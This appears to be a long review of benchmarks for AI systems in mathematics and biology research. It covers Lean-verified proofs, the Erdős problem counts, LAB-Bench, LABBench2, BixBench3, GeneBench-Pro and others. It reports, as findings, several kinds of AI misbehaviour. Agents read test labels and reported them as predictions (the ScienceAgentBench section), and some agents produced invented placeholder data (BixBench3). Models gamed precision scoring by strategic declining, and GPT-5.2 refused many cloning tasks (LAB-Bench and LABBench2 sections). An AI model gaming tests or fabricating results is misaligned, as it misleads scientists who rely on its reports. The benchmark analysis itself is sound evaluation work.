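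Readers therefore need to check that the proof contains no gaps or extra assumptions, and that the formal statement means what mathematicians understand by the Riemann hypothesis. This is far less work than reading the argument, and it doesn't require trusting the person or model that wrote the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A 76,000-line version followed a few days later, and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both by computer.

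The kernel's check doesn't show how much of the proof Alpöge wrote. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By this account, an expert supplied direction early on, when a wrong choice could have wasted the rest of the effort, and the model did most of the later work. This is a remarkable achievement for the model, but it isn't evidence that Claude would have found the proof if simply asked to prove the hypothesis.

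A proof checker also cannot determine where an idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method for Navier–Stokes after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, but the company says that Buckmaster's prompts over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without any outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). The new proof shows that the pair had serious expertise on the problem, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI knew. The dispute does not affect whether either proof is correct.

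This dispute resembles the one over the CRISPR-like system. In both, researchers with unpublished results had used an AI company's tool before that company announced something similar. Even if no information passed between them, outsiders would find that hard to confirm. Such disputes will probably become more common as more scientists use these tools.

A finished proof also contains no trace of failed attempts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes results on ten open problems that OpenAI released in August 2026, each with a certificate in Lean. All ten are correct, but the certificates don't show how many other problems the model tried without success. They also don't show how many attempts it made, since an agent with a proof checker can discard its failures and try again. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes judging such systems by what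 they discover, how reliably they discover it, and how much human work "remains hidden in the result".

### The count behind four Erdős solutions

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* reports the failures as well as the successes from Google DeepMind's trial of Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. The work is called semi-autonomous because people did part of it. Of the 200 candidate solutions that mathematicians could grade conclusively, 137 were wrong, 50 were correct but answered a different reading of the question, nine were already in the literature and four were new.

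All 137 faulty solutions had passed the agent's own checker, which reads arguments written in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean's kernel, a formal proof checker, would have caught these errors and is evidently much more reliable than this kind of screening, at least with the November 2025 model that Aletheia used.

Formal verification would not have helped with the 50 correct arguments that answered the wrong question. Erdős often stated problems briefly, and a literal reading can make one trivial. A formal proof of the trivial version would still pass the kernel's check. This problem hardly arises for a famous conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians agree on its exact statement. But for hundreds of obscure problems, somebody has to read each statement and judge what its author meant.

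The number of new solutions is the least certain of these counts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the study counted five apparently new solutions and eight that were already in the literature, whereas the later count is four and nine, probably because an earlier solution to one of the five came to light. The label "open" in the online database means only that its editor does not know of a solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used that model to find published solutions to ten problems that the database had not marked as solved. Another problem that AI solved, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's mathematics Olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

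The success rate of about 0.6% depends heavily on the collection, which mixes problems that experts had tried hard to solve with others that had received little attention. It also predates the autumn proofs by most of a year, so it is a poor guide to how the latest models would do on the same list. The full count is still useful because it shows how much checking four results required.

### What developers disclose

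Such complete counts are unusual, although many developers publish some of the material that a reader would need. Ding and colleagues' August 2026 audit of 24 systems found that developers had released the code of 20 (83%), the prompts of 17 (71%), and random seeds or execution traces for only nine (38%). A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices so that someone else can repeat a run, and a trace is a log of what the agent did. Other people can use the code alone to start a new run, but it may turn out differently. Seeds and traces help them examine the run behind the published result.

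Only nine systems (38%) came with a method for checking whether their results were new. This is a substantial gap, given the experience with the Erdős problems and A-Lab's compounds. Without such a check, a result may be called new only because the agent had not found the earlier work and its developers did not know of it.

Developers did better at explaining how they had selected the results they published, which they did for 16 of the systems (67%). But such an explanation doesn't show how often a system succeeds. For example, the audit credits the second version of The AI Scientist with disclosing its selection, and its developers were open about choosing the best manuscripts, but they also said they had not measured the system's success rate.

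The audit's figures for code, seeds and traces deserve more confidence than those for novelty checks and the disclosure of selection. A second rater, who saw only abstracts, agreed with the first 90% of the time on which materials the developers had released, but only 60% of the time on the other two. Abstracts seldom mention novelty checks or selection, so the low agreement may reflect the second rater's limited information more than mistakes by the first. Even the figures for code, seeds and traces record only what developers had made public, because Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code would run.

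## LAB-Bench and later tests of laboratory knowledge

In July 2024 FutureHouse, the organization behind Robin, released the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, or LAB-Bench, an early test of whether language models could help with laboratory biology. It has 2,457 questions. Rodriques (2024) explains in *LAB-Bench* that FutureHouse wanted to test models on the tasks that make up research, such as finding a result in a paper, reading a figure or planning how to join pieces of DNA. Most science tests of the time measured knowledge instead. The models only answer questions about these tasks, and nobody carries out an experiment.

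### Multiple choice and the option to decline

Seven of the eight categories cover the research literature, supplementary files, databases, figures, tables, protocols (the written instructions for an experiment), and DNA and protein sequences. The eighth has 41 longer problems about cloning, which here means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier that cells will copy. FutureHouse expected a trained molecular biologist to need at least ten minutes for each problem.

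In an invented example of the format, a protocol uses a DNA-cutting enzyme that works best at 37 °C, but the question writer has changed the temperature to 4 °C. After an hour, the DNA is still in one piece. The model can choose to warm the mixture, add more dye, use a larger tube, start with less DNA or decline to answer. The question tests whether the model can trace a bad result back to the step that caused it.

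FutureHouse chose multiple-choice questions because it did not think models could grade written answers reliably in 2024. But this format lets a model that knows nothing about the enzyme rule out the tube and the dye, and then guess.

Because models can decline to answer, there are two ways to score them. Accuracy is the share of all questions a model gets right, and precision is the share it gets right of those it attempts. A model that attempts 40 questions out of 100 and answers 24 correctly has an accuracy of 24% and a precision of 60%. High precision is valuable in an assistant if the model answers the questions it can work out and declines the rest. But Rodriques found that some models beat chance on precision in the cloning problems by declining the hard ones and guessing on the easier ones, though they couldn't work out any of the answers.

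Human experts also took the test as a baseline. They could use any tools except AI chat tools, whereas the models had no tools. Every model did much worse than people in every category, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had slightly higher precision on the table questions. The comparison favored people on literature, databases and sequences, where many questions require a search engine or special software. It was fairer on figures, tables and protocols, but the models mostly did badly there too. On figures, all of them except Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed close to chance.

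The human baseline for cloning is less reliable. Evaluators often decided that these laborious questions were not worth their time, so the score may understate what trained molecular biologists can do.

### Solved and unsolved parts

Models have since overtaken human experts on the figure questions. *Section 6*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 79.7% without tools and 89.0% with them, compared with 77.0% for experts. The tools let a model crop the image and run code on it. They helped the older Claude Opus 4.6 even more, raising its score from 58.5%, far below the experts, to 75.1%, roughly level with them.

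*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have also passed the human score on cloning, but repeats the warning about that baseline, which came from people who often skipped the questions. Rodriques had suggested that high accuracy on the cloning problems would probably be enough to make a model useful to molecular biologists, but passing the human score requires much less than that. The database questions remain difficult even for recent models.

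FutureHouse published 80% of the LAB-Bench questions and kept the rest private to detect contamination. The private questions matter more now that the published ones have been available for two years.

### LABBench2 and the change to open answers

Laurent and colleagues, most of them at Edison Scientific, built LABBench2 as a successor to LAB-Bench because several parts of the original had become too easy. It has 1,912 tasks, but each figure and table question appears in three versions, so the number of distinct tasks is closer to 1,500. Nearly all the tasks require the model to produce its own answer.

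| Skill | LAB-Bench (2024) | LABBench2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in documents | Research papers | Also patents and clinical trials |
| Reading figures and tables | The model receives an image | It receives an image, the whole paper or only the question |
| Using databases | Entries in some biological databases | More databases and more obscure entries |
| Handling sequences | The sequence is in the question | It is in the question, in a file or somewhere online |
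| Troubleshooting protocols | Choosing an option | Naming the error, often in a longer protocol |
| Planning cloning | One narrow aspect of a project | The complete procedure, including materials |

In a new category, the model must explain why experts excluded a particular study from a review of the medical evidence. Laurent and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can notice a study's main flaw without a checklist.

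The same models scored 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench across the categories the two benchmarks share. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to the open-ended answers and the more realistic settings, in which a model may have to open a file or find a source. They also wrote new questions, so the drop can't be divided precisely among these changes.

The change in answer format could explain a substantial part of the drop. As an illustration, suppose a model can answer 60% of a set of four-option questions without seeing the options. It would score 70% if it guessed at random on the rest, and 80% if it could always rule out two wrong options first. With open answers it would score 60%, which is 10 to 20 points lower without any change in its knowledge.

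Open answers let a model guess in another way, by listing several possible errors in a protocol in case one is right. Laurent and colleagues therefore tell models to name only one error. They grade sequence tasks with code that tests the answer. For example, if a model designs primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where a copying reaction begins, the code simulates the reaction.

The three versions of the figure and table questions give better evidence about the other causes. Models do well when they receive the image, especially for tables, even though they have to write the answer themselves. They do worse when they receive the whole paper, and worse still when they have to find the paper first. The answer format and scientific difficulty are the same in all three versions, so the additional losses must come from locating the information.

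Opening a file appears to be a smaller obstacle than retrieving sequences. Most models handled sequences in files nearly as well as sequences in the question, and two models with tools did better on cloning when the long sequences were in files. Models did very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequences. They also did much worse on supplementary files, which mix spreadsheets, documents and figures, than on the main text of papers.

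Models still make errors on some tasks when they have all the information they need. On sequence questions, they scored lowest on tasks that involve picking a short stretch out of a longer one, such as designing primers. A model can have the principle right and still get a letter wrong. Tools that run code helped considerably and narrowed the differences between models, which suggests that missing biological knowledge was not the main problem in these tasks.

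Models can also score low because they refuse tasks. A UK government page, also titled *LABBench2*, describes a re-run in which GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the 14 cloning tasks on biosecurity grounds. The model grading the written answers refused to mark 11 of them, and the testers left those answers out of the results.

On Edison Scientific's leaderboard in August 2026, GPT-5.2 with tools ranked first, averaging 60.9%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.4% with tools and about 40% without. Both models predate GPT-6 Astra and its rivals.

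### LifeSciBench and requests from a colleague

OpenAI's LifeSciBench, released in June 2026 and described by Liu, Ho and colleagues, consists of 750 requests that a scientist might make of a knowledgeable colleague. The 173 scientists who wrote them all had a doctorate and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. A model receives the request and any files, can search the internet, and replies once. An automated grader marks the reply against a rubric averaging 25 conditions, and experts check a sample of the marks. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points.

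| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

OpenAI built both the test and the winning system, a specialized model called GPT-Rosalind. All five models failed 171 of the tasks (22.8%) on every attempt. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time, often because it missed a constraint or left a calculation incomplete.

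Another 453 experts reviewed the tasks, and more than 96% agreed that they were realistic and suitable. However, Liu and colleagues don't report how well experts perform on the tasks. Experts might score fairly low, because the tasks range from medicinal chemistry to clinical trials, and a specialist in one area might fail many tasks in the others.

One published example suggests that a rubric can penalize a good answer. The task supplies gene-activity data from a cervical tumor and asks for the one or two most promising targeted therapies. Its rubric gives points for five targets and for measurements of each. Liu and colleagues print the measurement points for only one target, but if the others carry the same weights, the total comes to exactly 100. A reply that covered only the best two targets, as requested, would lose 27 points and could lose only three more and still pass. Reviewers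 had checked that rubrics did not add requirements, so this may be an unusual case, but it shows that the grading may cause some failures.

GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks and 28.1% of those with files or links. These are different tasks, unlike the three versions of a LABBench2 figure question, so the ones with files may involve harder science. The model passed only 14.8% of tasks with a numerical answer. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) that stricter grading may explain part of this, since a nearly correct number can be marked as a failure. However, a scientist who orders DNA using a nearly correct sequence still gets the wrong DNA. The model did better on tasks that relate laboratory evidence to the treatment of patients, passing 57.7% of them.

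### Gels, plates and other raw data

Scientists choose the figures in their papers for clarity. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that tests built from these figures may miss the ambiguous images and failed experiments of ordinary laboratory work. It introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks released in November 2026.

DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in the laboratory, reports that OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme design company. The agent must interpret microscope images, instrument readings, bacterial colony plates, and gels, in which DNA separates into bands by size. It must also find errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. With a high reasoning budget, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

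That is a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra still made elementary mistakes. In one task, it correctly distinguished two patterns of bands on a gel, then matched them to the wrong samples and selected the wrong colony, an error that could spoil every later step. In another, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high, though that error might do little harm.

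DeepTech compares the models only with each other, but a similar test, *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how people would do. Its 161 tasks involve gels, microscope images, DNA maps and other working materials from the biotechnology industry. The models could not interpret these materials accurately, while scientists in the relevant fields found them straightforward.

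This is nearly the reverse of the result on LAB-Bench's figure questions, where the best model beat experts by 12 points. Those questions often require combining several details from an unfamiliar figure, which takes patience. Reading a gel depends more on having seen many gels, including bad ones, which rarely appear in papers.

### Choosing and running experiments

A model that does badly on these tests would probably make a poor laboratory assistant, since its mistakes would become bad instructions. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) that models from mid-2025 frequently gave beginners incorrect advice in a randomized laboratory trial. A high score is less conclusive. Rodriques regarded human-level performance on LAB-Bench as necessary but not sufficient for a valuable scientific assistant, partly because its questions leave out a lot.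 The question writers have already decided what is worth asking and, in many cases, which evidence matters.

A smaller test with a similar name, *LabBench*, removes some of this help. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics, gave agents the records available at the time, and asked them to commit to the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the conditions and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across the five agents tested, the success rate was 47% on conditions about identifying something and 21% on conditions about choosing or ranking. None met any of the 13 conditions about which experiment should come first.

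Reilly and colleagues then took five decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each, directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. With these hints, GPT-6 Astra made the same choice as the laboratory in all five. In one case, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. After GPT-6 Astra was told to put first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, its score rose from 20% to 75%.

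The hints suggest that the model had the necessary knowledge and failed to apply it. They don't show that its original choices were bad, because they steered it toward what the laboratory had done, and another experiment might have been just as good. In *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best experiment has no right answer and is hard to verify. Gamow Labs, which produced LabBench, sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in showing that models need it.

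Running the experiments avoids some of this uncertainty. In *LABBench2*, the announcement of that benchmark, Laurent (2026) says Edison Scientific wants to move its tests into the physical laboratory. Another benchmark, the AI Scientists' Last Exam, already does this, according to DeepTech. Its contributors include A-Lab's Gerbrand Ceder. Seven models directed 4,079 real experiments in automated laboratories. In one kind of task, a model had to find a mixture of liquids that matched a target color, usually within 12 rounds. With eight ingredients, none of 54 runs met the strict standard. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on optimization tasks in simulation but 16.46 on real equipment.

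Partway through some runs, the testers secretly made the equipment dispense the wrong amounts. Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that the system had changed. That diagnosis would probably have earned full marks on a written test. But Claude kept combining measurements from before and after the change, and did not get back to the target until the last round.

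## ScienceAgentBench, BixBench and later tests of data analysis

Data analysis is easier to test than laboratory work because an agent can do all of it on a computer, and code can compare its results with published ones. The main difficulty is that competent analysts often get different results from the same data. When an agent's answer differs from the published one, the agent may have made a mistake or a reasonable choice that the benchmark was not designed to accept.

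### ScienceAgentBench

Chen and colleagues drew ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics (the analysis of biological data by computer), computational chemistry, geography, and psychology and neuroscience. The agent receives a short instruction and a dataset, and has to write a complete Python program that does the analysis. If the program crashes or saves its output under the wrong name, the agent fails. Otherwise a script written for that task checks the output. Four examples:

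| Task | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Predict drugs' toxicity and approval status | At least 0.77 on a standard measure of prediction, for drugs kept aside for testing |
| Find antiviral drugs that might work against COVID | The top five match the reference program's top five |
| Work out from a motion sensor when a person fell asleep and woke up | Each result is almost identical to the reference |
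| Map the gaps in the coverage of Toronto's fire stations | A model judge gives the map at least 60 points |

Any method that predicts well enough passes the toxicity task. The COVID task is stricter, because another sensible model might rank the drugs differently and fail.

In early trials, some agents read the correct labels from the test data and reported them as predictions. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced those labels with dummy values. Where possible, they also removed five items from each test set, so that a program memorized from the original paper's code would load the wrong data and fail.

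The best agent at launch solved 33 of the 102 tasks (32.4%) with three attempts at each. Explanations from experts in the field raised this only to 34.3%. Even so, an agent could usually draft a meaningful program within ten minutes, while trained annotators needed at least two and a half to three hours to adapt an existing one.

Princeton University's public leaderboard for ScienceAgentBench seems to show almost no progress since the benchmark's launch. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, leads with 33.3%, one task more than the best agent at launch, although it was run only once. The newest models on the leaderboard are from August 2025, so it can't show how current models would perform. With a different scaffold, o3 solved only 9.8% of the tasks and cost more than two and a half times as much.

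Nobody seems to have published a ScienceAgentBench score for a current model, so the more recent evidence is mostly indirect. *SciNav* (2026) reports 16.1% on the benchmark with a new scaffold, but it used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested fifteen agents on 85 tasks that involve repairing or extending large scientific programs within an hour. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1%, Claude Opus 5 64.6% and OpenAI's Astra 63.1%, while eleven agents solved less than 40%. Princeton's team declared a related benchmark, *CORE-Bench Hard*, solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a new scaffold and the team corrected some grading errors. Current models would therefore probably solve well over a third of ScienceAgentBench.

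### Faulty tasks and the ceiling on scores

Some failures on ScienceAgentBench came from faults in the benchmark itself. In *BENCHGUARD*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare each task's instruction, reference program, grading script and software setup to find contradictions. They found 12 faults, each in a different task, that nine experts and several rounds of checking had missed. The benchmark's developers confirmed all 12.

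One task's instructions pointed to the wrong input file, and another's asked for something impossible. A third task's reference program confused the correlation *r* with R², two measures of how well predictions fit the data. In a simple case, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an R² of 0.81, so a script that checks for one value will reject an agent that correctly reports the other.

If all 12 faulty tasks rejected every correct solution, no agent could score above 90 out of 102, or 88%. The real maximum is probably higher, because some faults, such as an unspecified output format, affect only agents that interpret the instruction differently from its author.

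These faults explain little of the low scores in 2024. Even if all 33 tasks that the best agent solved were among the 90 sound ones, counting only those 90 would raise its score from 32% to just 37%. The faults matter much more for a strong agent, because they limit the maximum score to 88%. An agent that scores 85% can gain only three more points, not the fifteen it appears to have left.

### BixBench and its corrected questions

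In March 2025, FutureHouse released BixBench, a set of 296 questions about 53 real bioinformatics analyses. An agent has to explore the data, run an analysis and answer in its own words. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% correctly and GPT-4o 9%. With multiple-choice options, both did only slightly better than chance. When they could also decline to answer, they did worse than chance because they declined so often. Taking a majority vote over ten runs didn't help.

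Experts re-examined 50 of the BixBench questions and revised 17 of them, and the company Phylo published the result as BixBench-Verified-50. Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues, 21 of which concerned missing or ambiguous information. For example, one question asked for a comparison of patients with a control group, but the reference answer also adjusted for sex, so an agent that did exactly what the question asked would get a different number.

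Tu and colleagues used these 24 issues to test how well automated checks agree with experts. Five language models together identified 20, and the best single model identified 13. The models produced 383 findings in all, including duplicates, so an expert still has to sort through them. Some findings outside the 24 issues were useful. For example, all five models reported that one reference program silently discarded two samples, which the experts had not flagged. The audit cost less than $15. The comparison is not fully independent, because several of Tu's co-authors work at Phylo and a language model decided which findings matched.

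Scores have risen a great deal. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a BixBench score of 80.5% for GPT-5.5. In *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*, mirrorphysics reports that its agent Axon, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 92% on the corrected subset.

The rise from 17% to 92% overstates the improvement because the two tests differ. Axon answered multiple-choice questions that experts had reviewed, and it took a majority vote over five runs. Without the vote, it scored 89.2%. A fairer comparison is with the multiple-choice results of 2025, when models barely beat chance. The improvement is still very large by that comparison, though the set of questions is different. As mirrorphysics points out, it is often unclear which format other developers used, so their scores are hard to compare.

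Axon got five questions wrong in at least three of its five runs, and mirrorphysics attributes three of these failures to the questions themselves. One supplies a file that wrongly treats bacteria as having two copies of each chromosome. Another uses "essentiality" in the opposite sense from the one Axon assumed. Axon answered all three correctly after the company reworded them. An agent that reads the original wording as Axon did can score at most 94%, and the company considers the subset saturated.

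### BixBench3 and whole studies

BixBench3, released by Edison Scientific in August 2026, replaced single questions with the analysis behind an entire study:

| Version | Material | What the agent returns | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench (2025) | 296 questions about 53 analyses | A written answer | 17% at launch |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | 50 corrected questions | A chosen option, in Axon's test | 92% |
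| BixBench3 (2026) | 20 published studies | 138 data tables and similar files | 48% at launch |

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a research objective, raw data from a published study and instructions on which methods to use. The agent has up to 24 hours to produce between 4 and 14 output files ("artifacts"), most of them tables. Code then compares each file with the version the original researchers published. To prevent leakage, a language model reviews the agent's requests for web pages and blocks access to the study's paper and processed data.

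Of the 13 models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol did best. On average across the 20 tasks, it reproduced 48% of the tables closely enough to pass. Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 were within two points of it, and the weakest model scored zero. The average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43, and the most expensive attempt cost $525. Higher spending did not reliably lead to better results. Kimi K3 came second but cost about 58% less than models with similar scores.

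Models did much worse on the largest datasets. They averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100, and 0.10 on those with more. Koch and colleagues suggest that longer analyses give early errors more time to accumulate. But every agent had the same computer and time limit regardless of the size of the data, so some may have run out of time or space. These explanations are difficult to separate with only 20 tasks.

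The number of steps had a less regular effect. The average pass rate was 30% for tables made directly from the raw data, 44% for those two steps away, and 24% for those three or more steps away. The rate was lowest for the longest chains, as expected if errors accumulate, but the higher rate at two steps shows that the type of table also matters.

A model judge also labeled what went wrong in each attempt. In the lowest-scoring group, agents were about twice as likely as overall to quit before finishing all the tables, and about twice as likely to repeat a failing command without working out why it failed. In the 65 best attempts, only one agent quit early and none got stuck repeating a failing command. Low-scoring attempts also more often contained invented or placeholder data, which is worse for a scientist than a missing table because someone has to notice that the numbers are not real.

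Other failures had little to do with science. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.41, largely because it ignored the required format in three tasks, for example by renaming columns the grading code needed. Without those three tasks, it would have scored 0.455 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.458. A colleague could probably have used a table with renamed columns, but a program written to read the expected names would have failed.

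### From worm RNA to fourteen tables

One BixBench3 task is based on a study of how lacking the gene *tcer-1* affects the worm *C. elegans*. The agent receives RNA sequences from normal worms and two mutant strains, with three samples of each. Each sample has one set of messenger RNA sequences and one set of small RNA sequences. Messenger RNA carries the instructions for making proteins and shows how active each gene is, while small RNA can reduce gene activity.

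The instructions specify the programs, settings and cutoffs. The agent has to:

1. Remove poor-quality sequences, match the rest to the worm's genome and count how many belong to each gene or small RNA, adjusting for differences between samples.
2. Calculate how much each count changed in each mutant strain compared with normal worms.
3. List everything that at least doubled or at least halved in both strains, leaving out changes that could easily be due to chance.
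4. Combine the two kinds of RNA to find genes that became more active when their small RNA fell, or less active when it rose.

This produces 14 tables, most of which depend on the small-RNA counts:

| Result | Tables | Tables that depend on small-RNA counts |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted counts | 2 | 1 |
| Changes in each strain | 2 | 1 |
| Large changes in both strains | 4 | 2 |
| Both kinds of RNA combined | 6 | 6 |

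The grading code scores how well the rows, columns and numbers in a table of counts match the published ones, then multiplies the three scores. For example, an agent that scores 0.95 for rows, 1 for columns and 0.92 for numbers would get 0.87, which is above the pass mark of 0.80.

An agent's list of genes can fail even when the counts behind it are nearly right. If the published list has 100 genes and the agent's has 90, with 75 in common, the agent's list fails with an F1 score of 0.79. F1, the standard measure of overlap, is twice the number of shared genes divided by the combined length of the lists, here 150/190. The agent's numerical errors may be tiny, because a gene that rose 2.05-fold in the paper and 1.95-fold in the agent's analysis misses a twofold cutoff and drops off the list.

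Partial credit is the share of tables that pass. An agent that passes the four tables of counts and changes and the two complete combined tables, but fails all eight shorter lists, gets 6/14, or 43%. Each table either passes or fails, so a table that scores 0.79 counts the same as a missing file. A serious mistake in counting the small RNAs could make an agent fail ten tables at once and score no more than 29%, so the score does not show how many separate mistakes the agent made.

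The pass mark is probably too strict. Koch and colleagues asked experts to rate 25 tables produced by GLM 5.2, and set the mark at the average score of the tables that the experts considered at least mostly accurate. Unless those scores were nearly the same, a good number of these acceptable tables must have scored below the average and would fail. There is also no expert baseline, so it is unclear how often a person following the same instructions would match the published tables. Some of the published tables may also contain errors.

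### GeneBench-Pro and the choice of method

BixBench3 specifies which methods agents should use, because a valid alternative could give different numbers and be marked wrong. It therefore hardly tests whether agents can choose a method themselves. OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, released in June 2026, leaves the choice of method to agents in 129 problems, mostly about genetics.

In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) avoid the problem of multiple valid answers by simulating the data. They know how the data were generated, so they can check that reasonable variations in method lead to an accepted answer and that plausible mistakes do not. Each problem has 3 to 13 points (median 6) at which a wrong choice would change the result. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), estimated that a typical problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours.

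One problem concerns an inherited disease that can affect a child only if both parents carry a faulty gene. The agent must estimate the chance that someone who tested negative is still a carrier, and the resulting risk to a child. It must exclude signals that only look like the fault, and use control samples to work out how often the test misses carriers. It must also average over all potential partners, including those who never took the test. The correct answers are a 4.0% chance of being a carrier and a 0.28% risk to the child. An agent that counts only the tested partners gets no credit, even if it does everything else correctly.

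GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the time, or 31.5% in a more expensive mode. With its reasoning turned off, it passed only 3.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 12.0% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model from another company, passed 16.0%.

If a problem required six independent and equally difficult choices, a model with a 28.7% pass rate would get each one right about 81% of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were concentrated in certain problems. It never solved 46% of the problems and solved 30% of them at least half the time. It apparently lacked a workable approach to many problems, and more attempts would not have helped much.

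Li and Ho read some of the models' explanations and found that the models often noticed a warning sign but didn't change the analysis enough. In one problem, six measurements were supposed to reflect the amount of the same protein. GPT-5.5 corrected them for technical errors and then averaged all six. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that two did not follow the same pattern as the other four and correctly left them out. Agents in Gamow Labs' tests of laboratory decisions had a similar weakness.

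These examples come from selected runs, so they don't show how common the weakness is. Simulated data also lack some of the irregularities of real studies, such as missing documentation, so an agent could do well on GeneBench-Pro and still struggle with a real laboratory's files.

### BioMysteryBench and questions that experts could not answer

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions about real data, each with an answer that was established without relying on an analyst's conclusions. For example, an agent might have to use RNA sequences to identify a patient's virus, which a separate laboratory test had already identified. The agent can use any method and is graded only on its final answer.

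This design also allows questions that people can't answer. Up to five experts tried each question. At least one expert succeeded on 76, and none succeeded on the other 23 that remained after Anthropic removed four badly constructed questions. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 30% on these 23. Anthropic's examination of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, suggests two reasons for such successes. The model could recall details from a vast number of papers, and when unsure it often tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on.

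Comparing 30% with zero exaggerates the model's lead over people. A question entered the difficult group only if every expert who tried it had failed, so these experts scored zero by definition. Other experts would probably have solved a few of the questions. The 30% is the model's average over five attempts at each question.

Some of its successes may have been lucky as well. Of the questions that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, Anthropic counted how many it solved reliably:

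| | Solved in 4 or 5 of 5 attempts | Solved in only 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that an expert solved | 86% | 9% |
| Questions that no expert solved | 44% | 44% |

The 44% in the first column is the better evidence of ability beyond the experts', because guessing rarely gives the right answer four times out of five. A scientist who doesn't know the answer would still have trouble telling a reliable success from a lucky one without running the agent several times.

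As of November 5, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) leaderboard with 81.1%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6% and GPT-6 Astra with 79.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 37 cents per question, about an eighth as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show how much newer models have improved on the questions the experts could not solve.

### BioAgent Bench and altered inputs

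*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice bad data and give the same answer twice, using ten common analyses, such as identifying the viruses in a sample from a dolphin. Under normal conditions, Claude Opus 4.5 completed every required step, and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. These percentages are not accuracy scores, because the model judge prioritized evidence that the agent had finished the analysis over whether the numbers were right.

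Fa and colleagues then altered the inputs in three ways:

| Change | Result over ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Corrupted data | The agent noticed in seven |
| An irrelevant extra file | The agent wrongly used it in two |
| Unnecessary text added to the instructions | Completion fell by 28 percentage points on average |

The agent did not always stop when it noticed corrupted data. In three of the seven tasks, it worked around the problem, for example by downloading other data or switching to a different analysis. In one of the three tasks where it noticed nothing, it analyzed statistics that were obviously corrupted. Its mistakes with extra files were also elementary. When comparing genomes, it loaded every file with a certain ending, including one from an unrelated organism.

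The effect of longer instructions is the least certain of these results. Completion fell by 100 points in three tasks but rose by 75 in another. Extra text is unlikely to have helped that much, so the rise probably reflects variation between runs. Fa and colleagues ran each altered task only once and describe the results as suggestive.

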